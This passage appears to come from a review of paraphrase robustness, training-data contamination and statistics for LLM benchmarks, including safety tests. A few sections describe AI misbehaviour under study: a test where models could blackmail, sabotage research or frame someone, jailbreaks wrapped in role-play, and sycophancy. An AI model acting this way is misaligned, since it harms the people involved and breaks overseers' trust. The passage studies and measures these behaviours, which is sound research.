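The all-wordings accuracy for the mathematics benchmarks is uncertain because Faghih and colleagues publish conflicting values. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, it is 70.0 percent in one table and 87.2 percent in another.

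### How much changed meanings could explain

If 2 to 3 percent of the factual rewordings changed the question's meaning, and each question had eight rewordings, about 15 to 22 percent of the groups would contain at least one faulty rewording. These could account for many of GPT-4.1's conflicting outcomes, which occurred in 21 percent of groups on TruthfulQA and 30 percent on SimpleQA. They are a much weaker explanation for differences between the outcome for the original question and the majority outcome, since a single faulty rewording rarely changes a majority.

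Rewordings that change a question's meaning may matter more on GSM8K. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, weak and strong alike, while accuracy by majority outcome mostly moved by less than 2.5 points. A few faulty rewordings per question would produce this pattern, because they would lower every model's average accuracy without changing the majority outcome.

Adding GPT-5 as a second judge halved GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K, but Qwen3 0.6B's rate rose from 17.7 to 18.8 percent. The smaller model's instability therefore seems real.

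Faghih and colleagues do not report rerunning the original questions. Deterministic settings don't always produce identical responses, as Zhou and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V3, so some of the variation may not come from the wording. But Singh and colleagues saw models repeat the same errors at temperature 0, which suggests that wording causes at least some of the failures.

### Stable rankings and unstable answers

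A model's answers can change when questions are reworded, even if its rank among other models stays the same. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini reworded each question five times, and the answer options stayed in the same order. On average, the models changed their answer on at least one rewording for 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

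Most models also scored lower on the rewordings. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. To compare rankings, Lunardi and colleagues drew one random wording per question, calculated each model's accuracy and repeated this 1,000 times. The ranking by median accuracy closely matched the original one on every benchmark, with a Kendall correlation above 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 means that about 95 percent of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

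Rankings can stay stable because changes on individual questions largely cancel out in a long test. In the earlier example of 100 paraphrase groups, 20 with mixed outcomes, keeping one random wording from each group gave the score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 10,000 groups in the same proportions, it would be about 0.2 points. Many safety tests have a few hundred prompts, so their rankings are probably less stable than those of large benchmarks.

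The models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and rewording the questions is unlikely to reverse such large differences. The top five were only four points apart, and a high correlation across all 34 models is weak evidence that those five would stay in order.

Testing one wording per question may rank models adequately but still give an inaccurate measure of how dependable each one is. On TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues measured an original accuracy of 70.6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 72.9 percent for Qwen3 8B in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Their all-wordings accuracies were much further apart, at 48.9 and 61.5 percent. Some of this gap could come from differences in the questions, since the results cover 395 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 262 for Qwen3 8B.

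Consistency alone is not a reliable guide to quality either. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if each always chose the same option number. Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

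Lunardi and colleagues did not check the rewordings by hand. They point out that average accuracy was 54 percent on both the first and the last rewording of each question, but the averages would also match if both sets contained the same share of faulty rewordings. A faulty rewording would tend to make every model fail, which would lower accuracy without changing the models' ranking. Rewordings that changed a question's meaning could therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy.

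### When rewording changes a ranking

Faulty rewordings can change how models rank when their scores are close. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) audited MathCheck, a published test that includes reworded mathematics problems. They flagged a rewording if at least three of four models solved the original problem but failed the reworded one, and found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A person needs to check the flagged rewordings, because most of the models could also fail a valid but difficult one, and deleting it would make them look more consistent than they are.

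Thomas and Thomas also tested nine models on 103 mathematical theorems, each reworded in up to eight ways. Claude Sonnet failed on 16.7 percent of the rewordings that reversed the order of a comparison, such as changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", while GPT-4o failed on none. When the rewording spelled out a definition, GPT-4o failed on 10 percent and Claude on 6 to 8 percent. The models' ranking therefore depends on the mix of rewordings in the test, which a near-duplicate filter could change. The filter would probably delete more reversed comparisons than spelled-out definitions, because reversed comparisons reuse nearly all the original words.

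All-wordings accuracy can also exaggerate differences in consistency, because it falls as a model makes more errors of any kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86 percent and an all-wordings accuracy of 50 percent, while DeepSeek V3 had 96.4 and 82 percent. If errors were independent across six wordings, all-wordings accuracy would be 40 percent (0.86⁶) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 80 percent (0.964⁶) for DeepSeek V3. Most of the 32-point gap between the models therefore follows from their difference in accuracy.

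To reduce this effect, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 still failed on at least one rewording for 41.9 percent of them, and DeepSeek V3 for 4.7 percent. All the theorems are true, however, so a model that answered "true" to everything would appear perfectly consistent.

### Medical questions

A patient and a doctor may describe the same symptoms in different words, and a model that changes its diagnosis as a result could cause harm. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

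The meaning of these 2,000 rewordings was checked more thoroughly than in the other studies in this section. A rewording was kept only if at least two of three entailment models assigned a probability of at least 0.85 both to the original implying the rewording and to the reverse. This left 1,776 rewordings, which two language models and a clinician then reviewed. The final set contained 1,761.

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some of them trained on medical text. For 15 to 37 percent of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. Medical training did not reliably make models more stable. Rewordings that reframed the question or replaced clinical terms with everyday ones tended to affect the most answers, while those that altered abbreviations or switched between active and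 passive voice generally affected fewer.

Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was both the most accurate and the least stable model on MedQA. It answered 72 percent of the original questions correctly, but rewording changed whether it was correct on 37 percent of them. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest rate of change, at 15 percent, but answered only 29 percent correctly, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options.

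A model's stated probability for its answer was a poor indicator of these problems. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 90 percent confidence on MedQA but answered 40 percent of the questions correctly. Across models, changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in answers.

The checks make it unlikely that changes in meaning caused most of the instability, although only one clinician reviewed the rewordings. Alkaeed and colleagues did not test the models on the 239 rejected rewordings, so the effect of the stricter checks is unknown. Their setup probably added some instability. They compressed the models' weights to save memory, and in 13 of 16 comparisons this raised the share of questions whose correctness changed. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, the share rose from 12 to 20 percent. The models also had to choose an option without reasoning first.

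Medical models that interpret images show a similar pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on questions about tissue slides. Rewording changed the answers for 8 to 23 percent of the questions but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### Models from late 2026

The newest models are more accurate on easy questions but still occasionally get some wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after late July 2026. The test has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times.

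GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4 percent. A stricter score is the probability of getting all 16 tries right, four on each of the four prompts in a group. On that score, GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7 percent.

A single error sharply lowers the stricter score. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 tries on a group right. The prompt with the error has five correct tries out of six, so the probability that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15. The group therefore scores 33 percent, although the model was right 96 percent of the time. The score does not distinguish an error caused by the wording from one caused by chance.

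The four prompts in a group are near-duplicates but not always paraphrases. Some change a name or a detail of an image, and the correct answer may change too. If a filter kept one prompt from each group, the stricter score would tend to rise because it would require only four correct tries instead of 16.

Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts in a way that probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it. Finally, they cut each group from five prompts to four, usually by dropping a redundant variant that models found easiest. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of rewording a written question.

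Another recent study found little effect from wording, though on slightly older models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compares 30 identical runs with five reformulations of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. Both models gave answers with very similar meanings in both conditions, and on 13 of the questions GPT-5 was more consistent across reformulations than across identical runs. The study measured similarity of meaning but did not grade correctness, so a model that repeated the same mistake would have scored well.

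## Near-duplicates shared by training data and tests

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Developers therefore compare their training data with the tests they plan to report results on and delete the training documents that match, which they call decontamination. This is near-duplicate filtering between two datasets instead of within one. Most developers look for shared wording, so paraphrases of the test questions stay in the training data.

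### Filtering by shared word sequences

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a current version of the procedure. The developers split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, then searched every training document for sequences of eight consecutive words or tokens (8-grams) that also occur in a test item. They ran the search for 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. Matches made up at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of the data. The report says that the search misses paraphrased or translated test items. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large set of translated training data, traces the method to GPT-3 and warns that translated test items can go undetected and still inflate scores.

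A filter that matches eight-word sequences can miss a near-duplicate after very little rewording. "How do I cancel my gym membership?" has only seven words, so it contains no such sequence. "How do I cancel my gym membership before the end of the month?" contains six, but all of them include "membership", so replacing that word with "contract" leaves nothing for the filter to match. In a longer text, changing every eighth word is enough.

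The filter can also flag unrelated texts that share a stock phrase. To avoid this, *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, uses a shared 8-gram only to select pairs of texts, which it then aligns token by token. According to the report, this discards chance overlaps and still catches light paraphrases. But a paraphrase that doesn't share eight tokens in a row with the test item never reaches the alignment step.

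### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for duplicates that filters that match wording miss. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that is worded differently from a test item but is so close in substance that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such examples soft contamination. The definition covers paraphrases as well as training examples that pose a more general version of the test problem.

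Researchers searched for near-duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They embedded a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data and everything from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 candidates from each training dataset, drawn from the top 0.1 percent by cosine similarity. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

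Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. The search found none for MuSR, whose items are long murder mysteries. It also found that Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected that error.

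The MBPP result is the more reliable of the two programming results. About 40 percent of the sampled top matches for MBPP were duplicates, and the first judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates in a sample of 190 hand-labelled pairs. A small error rate matters more for CodeForces, because one wrong match is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If both checks wrongly accepted 1 percent of non-duplicate pairs, 63 percent of the problems without a duplicate would get at least one false match among 100 candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates, but false matches could make the CodeForces figure too high.

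They then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table gives the share of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
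| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed some of the easiest matches before anyone counted them. The filters might remove a larger share of the duplicates in raw data. But the table shows that running more filters of the same kind on already filtered data would achieve little.

### The effect of practising on duplicates

To measure how such duplicates affect test accuracy, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control test of a related skill. If accuracy rises on the half not used in training but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalisation, meaning that the model has become better at this particular test but not at the wider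 skill.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Practised half | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR | similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
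| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by 22 points on stories the model had not been trained on, while the control's accuracy stayed about the same. Training on rewritten stories helped as much as training on exact copies, so the model was not simply memorising answers. It may have learned how MuSR's mysteries are constructed, or it may have learned Opus's way of reasoning, since better teacher models produced larger gains.

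The unchanged score on the control, TrueDetective, is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR. TrueDetective is a set of detective puzzles on which guessing would score about 24 percent. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, so the test may be too hard to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. The comparison with similar texts is also weak evidence, because nothing in Olmo's data resembled a MuSR story, and the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

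The pattern was different on MBPP. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the practised half and only 2.4 on the other, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates, here alternative Python solutions to the same tasks, raised accuracy on the two halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points. They also raised accuracy on the control, a programming test called HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. The model seems to have become better at programming, so calling the whole gain inflation would be wrong.

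On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made almost no difference. A heavier rewrite, which also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, lowered accuracy to about 28 percent on both halves. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles.

These experiments used a far higher concentration of duplicates than real training data would contain. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another set in which each of 125 MuSR stories had four duplicates among 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the MuSR stories without duplicates in training than versions trained on clean data. More than half of Olmo 3's 11.4-point gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

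The rate of duplicates, 4 in 10,000 for each story, is less realistic than it sounds. It comes from MBPP, where duplicates are very common, whereas Olmo's training data contained no duplicates of MuSR items. The experiment's training set also included duplicates of all the practised stories at once, so rewritten murder mysteries made up 5 percent of it.

Contamination can distort a consistency score in either direction. If the training data contain only the published wording of a question, the model will tend to do better on that wording than on a new paraphrase, so it will look brittle. Safarzadeh and colleagues explained their results on older database benchmarks this way. If the data contain many rewordings, the model may look steadier on that test than it would on new questions. Removing near-duplicates from the test set does not correct either problem.

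### Replacing the threshold with a judge

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend training and releasing a small model that decides whether two items are semantic duplicates, to replace thresholds on embedding similarity. Thresholds work badly because the most similar items are often not duplicates. In their search, only 60 to 85 percent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of problems, although many more problems had a duplicate further down the list. The classifiers they trained are a first attempt, and may repeat the mistakes of the language-model judge that produced their training labels.

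Developers can also have a language model review the matches from an embedding search. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* when they checked public training datasets for questions from cybersecurity tests, using a similarity threshold of roughly 0.75 to 0.80. They also searched for exact matches and shared n-grams. The table gives the share of test questions that each method matched.

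| Training set | Test | Exact | N-gram | Embedding | Embedding and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | CyberMetric | 0% | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| Alpaca | CyberMetric | 0% | 0% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM | 83.1% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 74.9% |

Embeddings flagged 140 of CyberMetric's 500 questions as having near-duplicates in Tülu 3, and the judge confirmed three. Weerawardhena and colleagues think that embeddings match text that shares security vocabulary but not content. They also say the judge checked only a subset of the matches, so some of the drop from 140 to three may come from pairs it didn't check.

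The last row is a useful check because Primus-Reasoning was built from CTIBench tasks, so the contamination is real. The judge confirmed fewer questions as contaminated than exact matching had found, so relying only on embeddings and a judge would have left some verbatim copies in place.

### Separating leaked duplicates from the cost of less data

A model's score may fall after a developer deletes the contaminated examples from its training data and retrains it. The old score may have been inflated, or the retrained model may be worse because it was trained on less data.

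In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how people would rate an image caption. The training set for one of these models, Pearl, contains 68.4 percent of the samples in a test set called Polaris, nearly always with the same human ratings. When the researchers retrained Pearl without the shared samples, its score on Polaris (a rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100) fell from 61.3 to 57.6.

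They then measured the fall separately for test samples that had leaked and for those whose image Pearl had never seen:

inflation = fall on leaked samples − fall on unseen samples

A general loss of quality lowers scores on both leaked and unseen samples, so subtracting one drop from the other cancels it out. Pearl's score fell by about 6.4 points on the leaked samples and 1.2 on the unseen ones, so the estimated inflation is about 5.2 points.

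To check whether the size of the training set explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues made another version that kept the leaked samples and deleted the same number of others. The deleted samples resembled the leaked ones in the number of ratings and the range of scores but had no copy in any test. The Pearl trained on this version kept its full advantage on the leaked samples, with an estimated inflation of 7.2 points, so a smaller training set cannot explain the gain. The advantage also grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points as training continued, while scores on the other samples barely changed.

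The same test gave a different result for DENEB, another captioning metric. Half of Polaris had leaked into its training set, but the estimated inflation was only 0.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 0.8. The share of a test that has leaked is therefore a poor guide to how inflated the score is. One reason for the difference may be that Pearl's training set contains each leaked caption 6.4 times on average, while DENEB's contains it once. If so, removing repeats within the training data could weaken the effect of a leak the developer has not found.

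The subtraction works only if leakage raises accuracy on the leaked items alone. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose by about 22 points on both the practised and the unpractised half, so the subtraction would have shown no inflation. For soft contamination, the comparison group has to come from a different test of the same skill, and the model must score well above chance on that test.

### Safety training that resembles the test

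Safety tests can also leak into training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared safety training data with three tests and found matches for 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, and 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. Of the BeaverTails matches, 185 were word for word, and the study dropped all 196 before scoring. The low count for AdvBench is only partly reassuring, because AdvBench contains two dozen slightly different requests about bombs, and any broad safety training set is likely to include that request in some wording.

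In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on scenarios similar to those in a test. In the test, a model faces fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the responses also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1 percent with roughly three times as much data.

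Training on test-like scenarios improved the test score much more than the behaviour the test was meant to measure. The training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. A word-overlap filter probably wouldn't have flagged the training scenarios, because they were new stories.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on conversations that looked quite unlike the test. In each one, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. The quality of the responses mattered most. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when Claude did not rewrite the responses as a final step, but skipping a similar rewrite of the prompts made no clear difference.

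### Consistency training

Some researchers deliberately train models on near-duplicate requests. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a plain request with the same request wrapped in text that shouldn't affect the response, such as a role-play story or the user's own opinion. They fine-tune the model to answer the wrapped request with the response it gave to the plain one, so nobody has to write the target responses.

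For harmful requests, the data included only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The method copies whatever the model does with the plain request, so including pairs in which the model complied with the plain version would teach it to comply every time.

Training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on the ClearHarm test, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The table compares this method, which trains the model's responses to match, with a variant that trains its internal states to match. Each figure in the table is an average over two tests.

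| What the training matches | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Internal states | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The two tests of harmless requests had only 86 and 105 prompts, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would prevent the extra refusals, but they did not try it.

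Liu and Chu found that forcing a model's internal states to be equal made it less sensitive to wording. Irpan and colleagues found that equal states aren't necessary. When they trained one model to match its responses to two versions of a prompt, its internal states for the two versions moved further apart even as its behaviour became more consistent.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model respond to the wrapped prompt during training and correct it token by token. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain prompt and assigns its own probability to each token the trained model produced. The penalty for a token is

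δ = log p(token, trained model, wrapped prompt) − log p(token, frozen copy, plain prompt)

If the trained model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the copy gave it 0.1, δ would be about 2.1, and training would make that token less likely.

This method cut the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs. It also preserved much of gpt-oss-20b's performance on three tests of general ability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning against jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy on them to single digits. Its advantage against attackers who adapt to the model is less clear, because the paper gives conflicting figures for how often defences held after ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract gives 87 percent, but the results section implies about 95 percent.

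Han and colleagues took their training and test requests from different parts of HarmBench. The MuSR experiment shows that training on one half of a test can raise the score on the other half with no sign of wider improvement. Irpan and colleagues trained on HarmBench but tested on two other datasets, and included attacks absent from the training data, so their result is better evidence of a general gain.

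Wrapped prompts are more extreme than ordinary rewording. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrases of factual questions, and it became more accurate across all the wordings of a question. The improvement carried over to PopQA, a question set not used for training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that makes a model's internal states more similar for paraphrased instructions and less similar for the same instruction with different inputs and outputs. That method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar wordings by 2.5 percent over standard instruction training.

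### Whether filtering removes useful variety

A wrapped prompt often contains the plain request in full, so a near-duplicate filter could easily delete one of the two. It could also delete rewordings that entered a safety training set by accident. Filtering might then remove the examples that teach a model to respond the same way however a request is worded. Apparently no one has published an experiment that tests this by filtering a safety training set and then measuring refusals across rewordings.

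The closest evidence comes from other kinds of models. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) trained an embedding model that takes written instructions, with and without 300 datasets that had diverse instructions. Without those datasets, the performance gap between the best and worst of five instruction wordings was substantially wider. But the model also had less training data and fewer tasks, which could explain the wider gap.

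*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compares a model trained on paraphrased instructions with one trained for the same number of steps on the original instructions only. Without that control, as the paper points out, a benefit from paraphrases would look the same as a benefit from more training. Adding paraphrases caused no detectable drop in success on the original instructions, where the change was 2.4 points with an interval from −3.6 to 8.4.

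Researchers have varied almost every part of safety training data except the wording of the requests. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests fixed and added unused tools and more varied background instructions, which produced a small but significant improvement on their tests. Others varied the refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) links repetitive refusals in training data to models that refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced one stock refusal with 15 phrasings, after which models answered more harmless requests. Training on the explanation alone, with no refusal statement, worked better still.

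In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested repetition and loss of variety separately by changing the data in the first half of a small model's training. In one version, they repeated a tenth of the examples ten times and discarded the rest. In another, they rewrote the examples in more common words and simpler structures. After a second half with normal data, the model's weights recovered from the repetition but, in Zou and colleagues' reading, not fully from the rewriting. The remaining difference was small: 77.2 percent of weight matrices were in the range they consider healthy after rewriting, compared with 78.6 percent for the normal model. They did not measure how the model responded to different wordings.

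A direct test on safety data would need three training sets:

| Training set | Intents | Wordings per intent | Copies of each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Filtered | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Filtered and repeated | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |

The researcher would train the same model on each set and test it on new intents, each worded in several ways. If pairwise agreement were 0.95 for the varied set, 0.88 for the filtered set and 0.91 for the filtered and repeated set, the loss of different wordings would account for 0.04 of the 0.07 fall and the smaller amount of training for 0.03. The effect of less training may be minor, since in *Similar Models Learn Differently* a single pass over a safety corpus had most of the effect of repeating it to more than twice its length. The researcher would also have to report each model's unsafe compliance and over-refusal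 as well as its agreement.

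## Keeping related prompts and correcting for them

A builder can avoid double counting without deleting any prompts by recording which group each one belongs to and using the groups in the calculations. Both the margin of error and the average need correcting.

### Clustered standard errors

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if the builder had drawn a different sample of prompts. For independent prompts, it is the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by the square root of n, the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a version from the social sciences for prompts that come in groups, called the clustered standard error:

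SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the outcome for prompt i (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and s̄ is the average outcome. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. The product is negative if the model fails on only one prompt in a pair; otherwise it is positive and the standard error grows. When outcomes within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

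In the earlier example, the 150 prompts were 50 requests in three wordings each. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 prompts, and the model responds the same way to all three wordings of a request. The ordinary standard error is 4.1 percentage points. Each group of three wordings has six ordered pairs, and each pair adds 0.25 to the sum, so the total across the 50 groups is 75. Dividing this total by 150², adding the square of the ordinary standard error, and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 7.1 points, the same as for 50 independent prompts.

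Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in several languages. The last column of the table is the correlation within groups that would produce the ratio if all groups were the same size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied correlation |
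|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 0.3 |

The MGSM result is the closest to the near-duplicate case because all the questions in a group have the same intent. Its 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones, which is nearly three times the 250 that would remain if a builder kept one question from each group.

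### The design effect

The clustered standard error requires the model's responses. To estimate the loss of precision beforehand, a tester can use the design effect, a formula from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, so the 1 stands for the prompt itself and m − 1 for the others in its group. The correlation ρ measures how closely the outcomes of two prompts in the same group match. At ρ = 0, the outcome for one prompt gives no information about the other, the design effect is 1, and every prompt counts in full. At ρ = 1, all prompts in a group have the same outcome, the design effect is m, and each group counts as one prompt.

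Golchin and Wetter's filter sorted AdvBench's 520 prompts into 207 groups, an average of 2.51 prompts per group. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 1.51 × 0.5, or 1.76, and the effective sample size is about 296. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 207. Nobody appears to have published ρ for AdvBench, and it would differ between models.

These figures are rough because the formula assumes groups of equal size. For unequal groups, m should be the average size of the group that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to, Σm_i² / Σm_i, which gives large groups more weight. Suppose three groups had 24, 19 and 17 prompts, like the most repeated topics in AdvBench, and the other 204 groups shared the remaining prompts equally. Then m would be 4.35 instead of 2.51, and the effective sample size would be about 194 at ρ = 0.5 and 119 at ρ = 1.

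The correlation is also closely related to consistency. For groups of equal size, with an overall failure rate of p,

pairwise agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Suppose two models each fail on 20 of 500 prompts, made up of 100 intents in five wordings each. The first model fails on all five wordings of four intents. Its agreement is 1, so ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 100. A builder who kept one wording per intent would lose no information about this model. The second, from the earlier example, fails on one wording of each of 20 intents and has an agreement of 0.92. Its ρ is slightly below zero, and the 500 prompts estimate its average about as precisely as 600 independent ones would. Keeping one random wording per intent would raise the standard error of that average from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Near-duplicates therefore add the most information about the models that respond to them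 least consistently.

### What a clean result can prove

If a model fails on none of n independent prompts, a common approximation called the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its true failure rate at 3/n. For 520 prompts, that is 0.58 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

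Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift a belief about the model. Suppose a tester is comparing failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. The probability of a clean result on n prompts is 0.99ⁿ at the first rate and 0.995ⁿ at the second. With 520 prompts, the second probability is about 14 times the first, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the ratio is only 1.3, because even a model with the higher rate would usually produce a clean result.

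Kaur calculates that AdvBench is large enough to meet three standards of evidence at a failure rate of 1 percent, but this assumes that its prompts are independent. The table shows the same calculation with the smaller effective sample sizes, again for groups of equal size.

| | 520 independent prompts | ρ = 0.5, about 296 | ρ = 1, 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate 95% upper bound after a clean result | 0.58% | 1.01% | 1.45% |
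| Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate gets a clean result | 0.5% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Evidence for 0.5% over 1% | 14 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

The three standards are doubling the odds in favour of the lower rate, multiplying them by ten, and keeping the chance in the second row below 5 percent. With 296 effective prompts, the test clearly meets only the first and narrowly misses the third.

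Kaur warns against using an effective sample size as a real count in an exact formula, because the effective sample size only corrects the variance. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. With groups of two or three prompts and ρ = 0.5, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.87 percent, compared with 1.01 percent in the table. The two methods agree at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1.

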